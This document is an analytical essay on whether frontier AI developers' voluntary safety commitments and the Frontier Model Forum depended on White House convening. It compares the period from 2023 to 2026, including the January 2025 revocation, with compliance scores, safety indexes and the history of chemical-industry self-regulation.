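# Did voluntary safety cooperation among frontier AI developers depend on government convening?

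## The question and what would count as evidence

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Since 2023 they have made safety promises at the White House and at international summits, founded joint bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum (an industry non-profit), and tested one another's models. Most of the promises are voluntary commitments, which are public pledges that no statute requires and that carry no penalty of their own.

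Government officials often provided the occasion for frontier AI developers to cooperate on safety. Convening means that a government brings firms together, sets a date or deadline, and publishes what they agree to, as the Biden administration did in 2023. A new administration withdrew much of the federal government's support for AI safety work in January 2025, then some of that support returned in June 2026. The period in between gives a rough test of whether the firms cooperated because officials convened them or had enough reasons of their own.

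### What "depended on" means

Cooperation depended on government convening if, without it, the firms would not have started cooperating, or would have started and later stopped. Nobody can observe what would have happened without convening, so the evidence is indirect. Knowing who first proposed cooperation and whether the firms already did something similar helps show whether they would have started without it. The best evidence on whether they would have stopped comes from a period when convening ceased and other conditions stayed roughly the same. The two answers can differ because firms may need a president's invitation to start meeting, then find the meetings useful enough to continue without his involvement.

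A commitment that stays on a company's website is weak evidence that the company is keeping it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 signatories of the White House commitments on their publicly disclosed conduct. They note that the commitments stayed in place when a later president rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor compliance. An unmonitored promise can stand for years while firms do little to keep it. The test is therefore whether the firms went on doing what they had promised, and whether they gave anything up to do it.

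It matters whether a firm gave anything up to keep its promise, because it may have promised only what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish reports after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether they acted differently than they might have without it. For the 2023 promises, the researchers found too little public information to settle much of this.

### Four things a government can do

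People often use "government involvement" for several activities that work in different ways, and the events of January 2025 affected some more than others.

Convening is the most visible form of government involvement. On 29 September 2026 the White House held a roundtable with technology executives, providing the venue, date and publicity, and the meeting ended in a voluntary accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord as having no formal enforcement mechanism.

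A government can also influence firms without convening them, by threatening regulation. Firms may then regulate themselves first, hoping to prevent or shape a statute. There is slight evidence of this in the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues report that the signatories said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

A government can also take part itself, usually as a tester. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department unit called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluations concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the unit has much of the government's technical expertise. A firm may value that expertise whether or not it cares about White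 House events.

Finally, a government can permit cooperation that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Competitors who agree on how to behave risk being accused of collusion, even if their motive is safety. Under the September 2026 accord, signatories meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. By then, plaintiffs had sued over the firms' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A presidential invitation may reassure a company's lawyers, but it does not exempt the company from antitrust law.

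### The federal stance, 2023 to 2026

The main dates are these.

- July 2023 to 2024: support. The Biden administration obtained its voluntary commitments from leading AI companies and, on 30 October 2023, issued Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* lists among its contents provisions for developers to share information about model safety with the government. The pre-release testing that CAISI now runs also dates from these years.
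- 20 January 2025: revocation. On his first day in office President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. His order, which the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) reproduces in full, cancelled 78 orders and memoranda at once. Its statement of purpose concerns diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, with nothing on AI. It also directed two senior White House officials to review whatever agencies had done under the cancelled orders.
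- 11 February 2025: the Paris summit. Vice President JD Vance told world leaders that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", in the transcript that appears in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. The United States stayed off a joint statement that more than 60 nations signed, as the Associated Press (2025) reported.
- July 2025: the AI Action Plan, the administration's programme for speeding up American AI development.
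- 2 June 2026: partial return. Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for government access to some frontier models before release. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls it a "notable departure" for this administration. The return had limits. The order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out, and the White House denied that it was overseeing models at all, in a post that King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes.
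- 29 September 2026: convening resumes, with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The weakening of federal backing that began with the January 2025 revocation goes by the name federal withdrawal in what follows.

### Why January 2025 to May 2026 is the best window

For about sixteen months the White House had stepped back from its earlier support, while the same firms were still operating with their earlier promises outstanding. Trump cancelled the AI order along with 77 other measures after an election, so it is hard to argue that the firms' safety record caused the withdrawal. If the firms had broken their promises first and the White House had then withdrawn its support, we could learn very little from the sequence.

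This period is still imperfect evidence. Convening and the threat of federal rules weakened together, so a firm that let a promise lapse in 2025 may have done so because it no longer had the White House's attention or because it no longer expected a statute. We can't determine which from the date alone. Government testing also continued through CAISI, so firms that kept sharing models with federal evaluators were still working with the government, though its role had changed.

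Other governments also kept up pressure on developers, though the US administration opposed some of it. France convened the Paris summit, with India as co-host. The Associated Press described Europe at the time as tightening its rules, and American states were legislating too. Through Executive Order 14365, which Taft's *Executive Order 14148* lists among later measures, the administration sought a single national framework in place of state rules that it saw as burdensome and fragmented.

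The window also has no sharp start or end. The Conference Board notes that Trump's team had signalled the repeal during the transition, so firms had some weeks to adjust beforehand. Near the end of the window, Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry figures. Executives with such access knew before June that federal interest was returning. The models had changed too. King & Spalding connect the June order with heightened attention to what frontier models could do in cyberattacks, and a firm with a more dangerous product has more reason of its own to be careful.

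These flaws weaken some inferences more than others. If a costly practice continued through the window, that is fairly good evidence that it did not depend on White House convening, although it may have depended on testing or foreign law. A lapse is harder to interpret because competition could have caused it under any president. The most informative event would be a new, costly joint effort that firms began between January 2025 and May 2026 without any official asking for it.

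### A simple model of when a firm keeps a promise

Some promises should be more sensitive to Washington than others, and a little algebra shows which. Suppose a firm keeps a promise when

r + p × s ≥ c

where r is the firm's private gain from keeping it, p is the chance that somebody notices a breach, s is the penalty for a breach that somebody notices, whether in law or in reputation, and c is the cost of keeping the promise.

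The numbers in the table are invented. The easy promise could be to publish a safety policy, and the hard one to delay releasing a finished model until testers are done with it. In both cases p is 0.5. Federal withdrawal lowers s from 10 to 4, because the White House is no longer watching, so a breach doesn't embarrass the firm in front of it, and a punitive law looks less likely.

| Promise | r | c | s | r + p × s | Does the firm keep it? |
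|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, before withdrawal | 2 | 3 | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| Cheap, after withdrawal | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Costly, before withdrawal | 4 | 8 | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| Costly, after withdrawal | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | No |

The inequality implies that the firm breaks its promise once s drops below (c − r) / p. That threshold is 2 for the cheap promise and 8 for the costly one, so if s falls from 10 to 4, the firm breaks only the costly promise. If r is at least as large as c, the firm keeps its promise under any administration, however far s falls. Joint action against a shared commercial nuisance probably belongs in this class, so its survival after the withdrawal would be weak evidence about promises that are costly to keep.

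The chance of detection can matter as much as the penalty. If p is 0.2, then even with federal backing at full strength, the costly promise is worth only 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 to the firm, against a cost of 8. A firm that was breaking a promise in 2025 may therefore never have kept it, if nobody was monitoring.

The four government roles affect different terms. Convening raises p, since outsiders can check a published promise more easily than a private one, and it adds to the reputational part of s. A threat of regulation also raises s, but only partly, because if one firm's breach leads to a statute covering the whole industry, that firm bears only part of the harm it caused. A government tester raises p for whatever it tests and may raise r if the firm learns from the results. Permission under antitrust law lowers c.

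The model leaves out at least two important things. It treats r and c as fixed, but they often depend on what rivals do. For example, a firm loses much less by delaying a release if the others delay too. The model also covers keeping a promise but not making one. Someone has to draft a text, call the competitors and negotiate the terms, and each firm would prefer that another did it. Convening may help most at this stage, by having an official take on the job.

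### Evidence from older industries

Chemical manufacturers ran something close to an experiment with s near zero. In October 1989 their US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. The industry's reputation had collapsed over the decade, most of all after the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. But a board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members chose their own targets and graded their own progress, no outsider had to verify that progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

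King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using the toxic releases that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. They found no evidence that membership sped up improvement. In their main regressions, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap lost statistical significance once they added fixed effects, which remove constant differences between firms. They are cautious about saying that the programme made things worse. Firms that took part also tended to be dirtier than their peers, which fits the suspicion that some joined to deflect scrutiny.

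An industry's improvement after a pledge does not by itself show that the pledge caused it. Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the study period, but members did no better than non-members, so the fall gives no reason to credit the programme. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the same article, the industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. That reply tends to support the criticism, because third-party verification is the outside check that King and Lenox had found missing.

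King and Lenox contrast the chemical firms with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body that the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful. Nuclear operators were fewer than chemical firms, regulation had reduced competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stood behind the institute as what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King later said in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

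Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary environmental agreements by industry in Europe. The "shadow of hierarchy" is the possibility that government will step in if firms do not act. Héritier and Eckert conclude that the threat of legislation makes firms willing to regulate themselves. Niclas Meyer, however, examined a case in intermodal transport, which moves freight by more than one means. The industry found the European Commission's threat to legislate very credible, but the threat did not have the predicted effect. A credible threat therefore looks like a common cause of self-regulation but not a sufficient one.

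Frontier AI resembles the chemical industry fairly closely in one respect. King and Lenox argue that chemical firms were protecting a shared reputation, because the public did not tell one company from another, and an accident at one AI developer plausibly harms the rest in the same way. King and Lenox also observe that antitrust rules often limit how far an association may punish its members, a constraint that AI firms share. But frontier developers are few, and small groups find it easier to cooperate without formal sanctions than an industry of 1,500 firms does. In that they resemble the nuclear operators, though they compete far harder and have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

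Measurement is the bigger obstacle because AI has no equivalent of the mandatory emissions reports. Wang and colleagues ranked the six members of the Frontier Model Forum in the top six places, apparently the reverse of the Responsible Care pattern, but their scores reflect what companies chose to disclose. The scores are also a single snapshot, so they cannot show whether membership changed companies' behaviour. The evidence ends on 31 December 2024, three weeks before the withdrawal began. Héritier and Eckert's finding applies more readily to Brussels or an American state capital than to the White House after January 2025, where the president was resisting sweeping AI legislation and firms had less legislation to head off.

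### What the three explanations predict

Government convening, the firms' own interests, or legal pressure from Europe and the American states may have kept the cooperation going. Each explanation implies something different about who initiates cooperation and what should have happened during the period studied.

| Explanation | Who starts new cooperation | January 2025 to May 2026 | What would count against it |
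|---|---|---|---|
| Government convening | Officials, with a text ready for a summit or a White House event | Few new joint efforts; costly promises lapse | Firms start something costly together without an invitation |
| The firms' own interests | The firms, after an accident or a commercial threat that they share | Whatever pays for itself continues; the rest weakens as competition sharpens | Firms go on paying for promises that bring them no visible return |
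| Law outside Washington | The firms, as a European or state law approaches | Practices that those laws demand continue; others weaken | Practices with no statute behind them last just as well |

Cooperation could survive a hostile White House because it serves firms' interests or because state or foreign law requires it, so survival alone cannot show which explanation is right. If a firm kept the parts of its safety policy that a European or Californian statute requires and quietly dropped the others, law is the better explanation. If it kept sharing information that no legislature had asked about, it presumably wanted to. The convening explanation also includes foreign governments. If officials abroad replaced the White House as host, cooperation would have moved to summits in places like Paris but remained just as dependent on governments.

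Timing can also make government convening look more influential than it was. A company that has already decided to publish a safety policy has good reason to wait and announce it at a summit, where ministers will praise it. Announcements would then cluster around government events even if governments had prompted none of the policies. Only the company's conduct before it was invited could show whether this had happened.

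## The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection (a chatbot start-up), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. His administration announced that they had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. These were the first major promises that leading AI companies made to a government.

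### How the firms came to sign

Officials made the first move in May 2023, when the president and vice president called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for the technology, according to the White House's fact sheet for the July event, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies then asked for another meeting, on cybersecurity threats, which the White House hosted. By July officials had also consulted 20 other governments about the commitments, work that no single company had much reason to take on.

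When the companies signed, officials were also preparing binding rules. They announced in the fact sheet that they were drafting an executive order and would pursue legislation. The text of the pledge, which has almost the same title as the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), describes it as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The invitation and the threat of regulation came from the same officials on the same day, so we cannot tell from the signing alone which of the two led the companies to sign.

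Eight more firms joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), calls the commitments a "bridge to government action". Apple signed in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence, bringing the total to 16.

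### What they promised

In shortened form, the signatories said that they would:

1. have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous flaws before release, a practice known as red-teaming;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments, and set up or join a forum for developing safety standards;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders;
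4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish a report with each significant new model, covering its abilities, limitations, proper uses and safety tests;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. support AI systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about the technology.

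Some of the commitments are worded much more firmly than others. Companies "commit to publish" reports on new models, and outsiders can check whether they do. They only "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, and it is hard to say what would break that promise.

The scope was also narrower than the list suggests. The July commitments that mention particular models cover only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. This excluded existing products and any future model that only matched the most powerful of them, so a company could release such a model without having committed to red-team it or report on it. For the September round, officials changed the threshold to the signatory's own most advanced model, which made more sense for firms that were not at the frontier.

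The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation replaced them, so the federal withdrawal in January 2025 did not give any signatory a reason, under the text, to stop following them.

### What some of them did already

The White House cannot take credit for practices that the firms had before they signed. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) describes red-teaming as something many AI companies already did. Another law firm's account, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), lists "significant new security testing" among the promised actions. Both descriptions can be right, because companies already tested their models in some way, but the text required a structured programme, with independent experts, that gave significant attention to dangers ranging from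 biological weapons to models that copy themselves.

Other promises also had precedents. OpenAI launched its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, in April 2023. Salesforce belonged to a task force, dating from 2019, that fights child sexual abuse material. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) points out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework six months before the event. The July text lists that framework as an example of the shared standards that signatories should adopt.

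Some of the promises also served the companies' commercial interests. Model weights are expensive to produce and valuable to a thief, and the signatories agreed to treat them as "core intellectual property". A developer would want to guard them without government prompting. The promise of a joint forum looks more like a new step, since four of the signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum five days later, though they had very likely begun planning it before the commitments were announced.

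### The Federal Trade Commission's power over broken promises

No statute requires companies to keep these commitments, but a company that breaks a public promise takes a legal risk. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. A broken promise about a product can meet that test, and the commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A first case typically ends in an order to stop, and the company faces fines if it violates the order.

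This power fits some of the eight commitments much better than others. If a signatory promised to watermark the pictures from its new image generator and then sold the generator without a watermark, customers could see the breach, and it might well have affected their choice. By contrast, nobody outside a company would know that its insider-threat programme was weak, and few customers would have chosen the product because of that programme. Companies could also rely on the scope clause in their defence, since the commission would first have to show that the model in question counted as more powerful than the frontier of its day.

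Section 5 sets a minimum for s, the penalty in the earlier inequality for a breach that somebody notices. Congress enacted that minimum, so the January 2025 revocation left it in place. But Section 5 does little to raise p, the chance that somebody notices, and the commissioners who decide which cases to bring are presidential appointees. The commission confirmed an investigation of leading AI developers in September 2026, more than three years after the first firms signed. The law may even discourage openness, because the commission could test each additional detail that a company publishes about its compliance.

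### Scoring the promises

The first attempts to check on the firms came around the commitments' first anniversary, in 2024. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories how they had addressed each commitment, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her findings, the companies had taken technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking and had funded safety research, but they could show less progress on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reports. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reached a similar conclusion, although several of its interviewees thought the commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation. Heikkilä relied on short replies from the companies themselves, so her article mainly shows what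 they said they had done.

Wang and her co-authors were more systematic. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on an excerpt from the text. A firm got one point if its own public documents showed that it did what the excerpt required, and zero if the documents fell short or the researchers found none. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of firm and indicator, agreed on 363, and settled the rest with their two co-authors. The team disregarded leaks, journalism and outside analysis, and gathered no evidence after 31 December 2024.

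The average firm scored 52% in one edition of the paper and 53% or 54% in others. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. Averages for the individual commitments ranged from 17% to 92%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average of the 16 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
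| Model weight security | 3 | 17% |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The 92% score for watermarking overstates how well the firms did, because half of them made no models that produce sound or images and the researchers gave those firms the points by default. Nvidia, for example, scored 15 out of 30, but four of those points were awarded by default. It earned 11 points on the 26 indicators that applied to it, or 42%. The eight firms that did make such models still averaged 84%, many of them by following an industry labelling standard called Content Credentials.

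The scores also differ by signing date. The seven firms that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0% and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Apple, the only firm in the third group, scored 13.3%. A two-month head start can hardly explain the 24-point gap between the first two groups, because both had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and her co-authors suspect that the commitments already suited the July firms' businesses better. Inflection's result supports this, since it also signed in July but scored only 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI. The other six July firms were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024, so their high scores may reflect early signing, forum membership, or the resources of a leading developer.

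### One commitment through the rubric

Model weight security has three indicators. A firm gets the first point for security controls that specifically protect its weights, not for good cybersecurity in general. It gets the second for a programme to detect insider threats to its models, and the third for giving access to the weights only to staff who need it for their jobs.

Anthropic earned the first point by describing controls such as requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. It earned the second because its safety framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities, indicated that it had an insider-risk programme. It missed the third because it discussed tools for managing access in that policy but did not state that they covered the weights. This gave it two points out of three, or 67%. OpenAI also scored 67%. It had described secure research environments and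 a service that controls access to the weights, but the researchers found no evidence of an insider-threat programme.

Eleven of the 16 firms scored zero, including Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. The full scoring table instead gives Palantir all three points by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. This raises the average from 17% to 22.9% and leaves ten firms at zero.

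A zero here is weak evidence that a firm failed to protect its model weights. Nvidia sells such security services, but it scored zero because it did not clearly disclose that it used them on its own models. The researchers acknowledge that companies also have a good reason to keep quiet about their defences. The low score for outside reporting of flaws is stronger evidence of inaction. A bounty only works if outsiders know about it, so a company that runs one has a strong reason to advertise it. Eight firms scored zero on that commitment, and most of them probably had no bounty for their AI systems.

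### Compliance while federal backing was strong

The scoring ended before the White House withdrew its support, so the withdrawal cannot explain why the average firm earned about half the available marks. If those firms did no better in 2025, that would not show that the withdrawal had reduced their compliance.

The scores also don't show that the pledge improved anything. The researchers have no figures from before July 2023, and their automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of that year, more than six months before anyone signed, so it could pick up things a company had already done. OpenAI's bounty and Salesforce's task force, for example, both earned points. The researchers also didn't score any companies that hadn't signed, so they had no comparison group like the one King and Lenox used for the chemical industry.

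The scores can be too low or too high. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything, so a firm could have kept several of the others without disclosing it and scored zero on them. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even where the same company did something that undercut it. Meta got a point for working with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Companies can judge themselves more generously than the researchers did. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers rejected this because that commitment concerns information beyond what is public.

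Some individual indicators bear more directly on the role of government. All 16 firms got the point for joining a forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with government, through agreements that gave the same institute access to their models. Firms could not have earned either point in this way without an official body to join or sign with. Seven firms got the point for sharing sensitive information on risks within a restricted group, largely through the industry's own Frontier Model Forum. Cost seems to have mattered too. Every firm described what its models could do, which also serves as marketing, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every risk on the list.

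### Scores on either side of January 2025

Nobody has repeated the White House scoring since the withdrawal. The nearest substitutes are two indexes that cover some of the same companies and have editions from before and after January 2025.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, awards developers up to 100 points for disclosing information such as the wages of the people who prepare their data. Ten developers averaged 37 points in October 2023. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) applied the same 100 indicators to 14 developers six months later, and the average rose to 58. Part of the rise may come from a change in method, because the researchers searched for the information themselves the first time and asked the companies to report it the second time. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average dropped to 40.

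That drop spans the federal withdrawal, but over the same period the researchers added new indicators and made several others stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also scored 13 companies, four of them for the first time. These newcomers could account for the whole fall only if all four had scored close to zero, which would put the average for the other nine at about 58. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, which the newcomers cannot explain, though the stricter indicators might explain some of it. The researchers attribute the differences between companies mainly to how much each one chooses to prioritize transparency, and they see little sign of industry-wide incentives.

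The other index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. The 2024 grades below come from an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The later grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

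| Company | Signed the White House commitments | 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | F | D | D+ |
| xAI | No | D+ or lower | D | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | No | D+ or lower | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | Not graded | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not graded | D- | D- |

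All four signatories had better grades at the end of 2025 than in 2024, the opposite of what the transparency scores would suggest. But a panel's grades depend on who sits on it and how strictly they grade. The number of indicators also rose from 35 to 37 between the last two editions, with both additions in the category for current harms.

The signatories' scores barely changed between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic's went from 2.67 to 2.66 and Google DeepMind's from 2.08 to 2.01, where 2.0 is a C. OpenAI's new C reflects a score of 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The scores of xAI and DeepSeek, which had made no promises to the White House in 2023, fell most. That counts slightly against the view that signatories needed the administration's attention to keep up their standards. However, the signatories also had the longest-established safety teams, and the July 2026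 edition appeared a month after federal interest had partly returned.

A company's overall grade can also hold steady while the company retreats on particular points. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ on risk assessment, a category with six indicators in both editions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. The two indexes agree little. Between 2024 and the end of 2025, for example, Meta lost nearly half its transparency score while its safety grade rose from F to D.

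## The Frontier Model Forum, 2023 to 2026

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, through which competing developers agree on safety practices and pay for safety research. Since 2025 its members have also used it to warn one another about dangerous flaws in their models. Five days before the launch, the founders had promised the White House they would set up or join a forum for developing safety standards. The forum continued after federal support declined, so its history is relevant to whether the firms needed officials to start cooperating and to continue.

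### The launch

In their joint announcement, published by OpenAI as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the founders said that governments and industry agreed on the need for "appropriate guardrails", and credited the US and UK governments, the European Union, the OECD and the G7 with important contributions. They planned to consult governments in the following weeks on the forum's design, and offered to support official efforts such as the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. They did not mention the White House commitments or suggest that any official had asked for the forum.

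Even so, the announcement resembles the White House's July pledge in two ways. The last of the founders' four objectives, supporting AI applications for problems such as climate change and early cancer detection, nearly repeats the pledge's eighth commitment. The founders also defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which is roughly the threshold that limited the pledge. Read literally, this definition excluded every company, including the founders, because only companies that developed and deployed frontier models could join. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* gives a later, more workable definition, under which a general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months.

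The founders did not say when they began planning. They probably didn't do all of it in the five days after the pledge, because four large companies had to agree on objectives, membership criteria and statements from senior executives. But on launch day they still had to arrange a charter, funding and a board, and they did not announce an executive director, Chris Meserole, until October. Plausibly, the companies had been discussing a joint body for some time and the White House event led them to announce it before it was ready.

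Fortune (2023) described the forum as a trade organisation the companies were forming "in an effort to craft new regulations and policies". On that view, the founders were responding more to the threat of regulation than to an invitation. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress to intervene, and by July officials were drafting an executive order. The launch is therefore decent evidence that government activity of some kind hastened the forum's start, but, like the signing of the pledge, it doesn't show whether the invitation or the threat mattered more.

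### Members and money

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale and has a record of working on safety. According to the forum's *Membership* page, it must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, support outside research and evaluations, and run safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". It must also commit to funding the forum's safety work for at least three years.

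The three-year minimum financial commitment makes continued membership less informative. It was not among the membership criteria at the launch, but the forum had added it by June 2025. If it bound the founders from the start, they owed money until July 2026, so none could have left between January 2025 and May 2026 without breaking the commitment. All four founders' public support for the forum's work in November 2026, after the three years had passed, is somewhat better evidence.

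Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, the day before governments opened an AI summit in Seoul. Joining also helped them meet the White House commitments, which both had signed ten months earlier. In the Forum's announcement, neither company's executive gave government as a reason. Nick Clegg of Meta spoke of sharing best practices with industry partners, and David Zapolsky of Amazon spoke of advancing science, standards and security. These statements are weak evidence that government played no part, since executives seldom say that they are joining something because an official expects it.

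The membership had not changed by June 2026. Meserole (2026) named the same six firms in *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to a U.S. House subcommittee. They did not include Inflection, the seventh company at the White House in July 2023, or Elon Musk's xAI.

The forum costs its members very little for companies of their size. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, and the forum says its members' fees fund it. Split equally among six members, $3 million would be $500,000 each. Programmes accounted for 55% of spending in one year and 61% in the other, and most of the rest went on administration.

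Revenue rose by half over a period that includes the federal withdrawal, but this doesn't show that the members became more committed, because membership also rose by half, from four to six. If all members pay the same fee, the two newcomers account for the whole increase. The accounts also leave out the time that members' own scientists, security staff and lawyers spend on the forum's work, which is probably the larger cost. The forum's working group on biological risks alone brought experts together every two months.

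### Output before and after January 2025

The table divides the forum's main output at 20 January 2025, when the federal withdrawal began, and 2 June 2026, when federal backing partly returned. The counts of briefs, reports, comments and testimony come from the forum's *Publications* page and run to the end of July 2026.

| Output | Before 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 to 1 June 2026 | From 2 June 2026 |
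|---|---|---|---|
| Issue briefs | 8, from 24 October 2023 to 20 December 2024 | 7, from 7 February 2025 to 12 May 2026 | 3, on 3 June, 7 July and 31 July |
| Technical reports | None | 5, on 22 April, 18 June, 30 June and 4 August 2025 and 13 February 2026 | None by the end of July |
| AI Safety Fund grants | First round, begun on 1 April 2024: $4 million to 12 recipients | Second round, November 2025: over $5.2 million to 11 recipients | No new round by the end of July |
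| Information sharing | Negotiations | Agreement announced on 28 March 2025; progress update on 16 February 2026 | No new agreement by the end of July |
| Comments to federal bodies | 2, on 9 September and 3 December 2024 | 3, on 14 March and 12 September 2025 and 9 March 2026 | None by the end of July |
| Testimony to Congress | None | None | 4 June |
| Rating framework for cyber jailbreaks | None | None | Version 1.0, out by 10 November |

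The forum published more after the withdrawal than before it, with eight briefs and reports in its first 18 months and 12 in the next 16 months or so. Some of the difference comes from the slow start, since the forum had no director for its first three months. It also published no briefs or technical reports between 4 August 2025 and 27 January 2026. But there is no sign that members lost interest once the White House stopped asking about safety.

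The technical reports explain how a developer can put a safety framework into practice, from deciding which capabilities are dangerous to hiring outside assessors. The forum published the first four between April and August 2025, when federal interest in such frameworks was at its weakest. It had already published briefs in 2024 on the components of these frameworks and on evaluation methods, so the reports continued an existing project.

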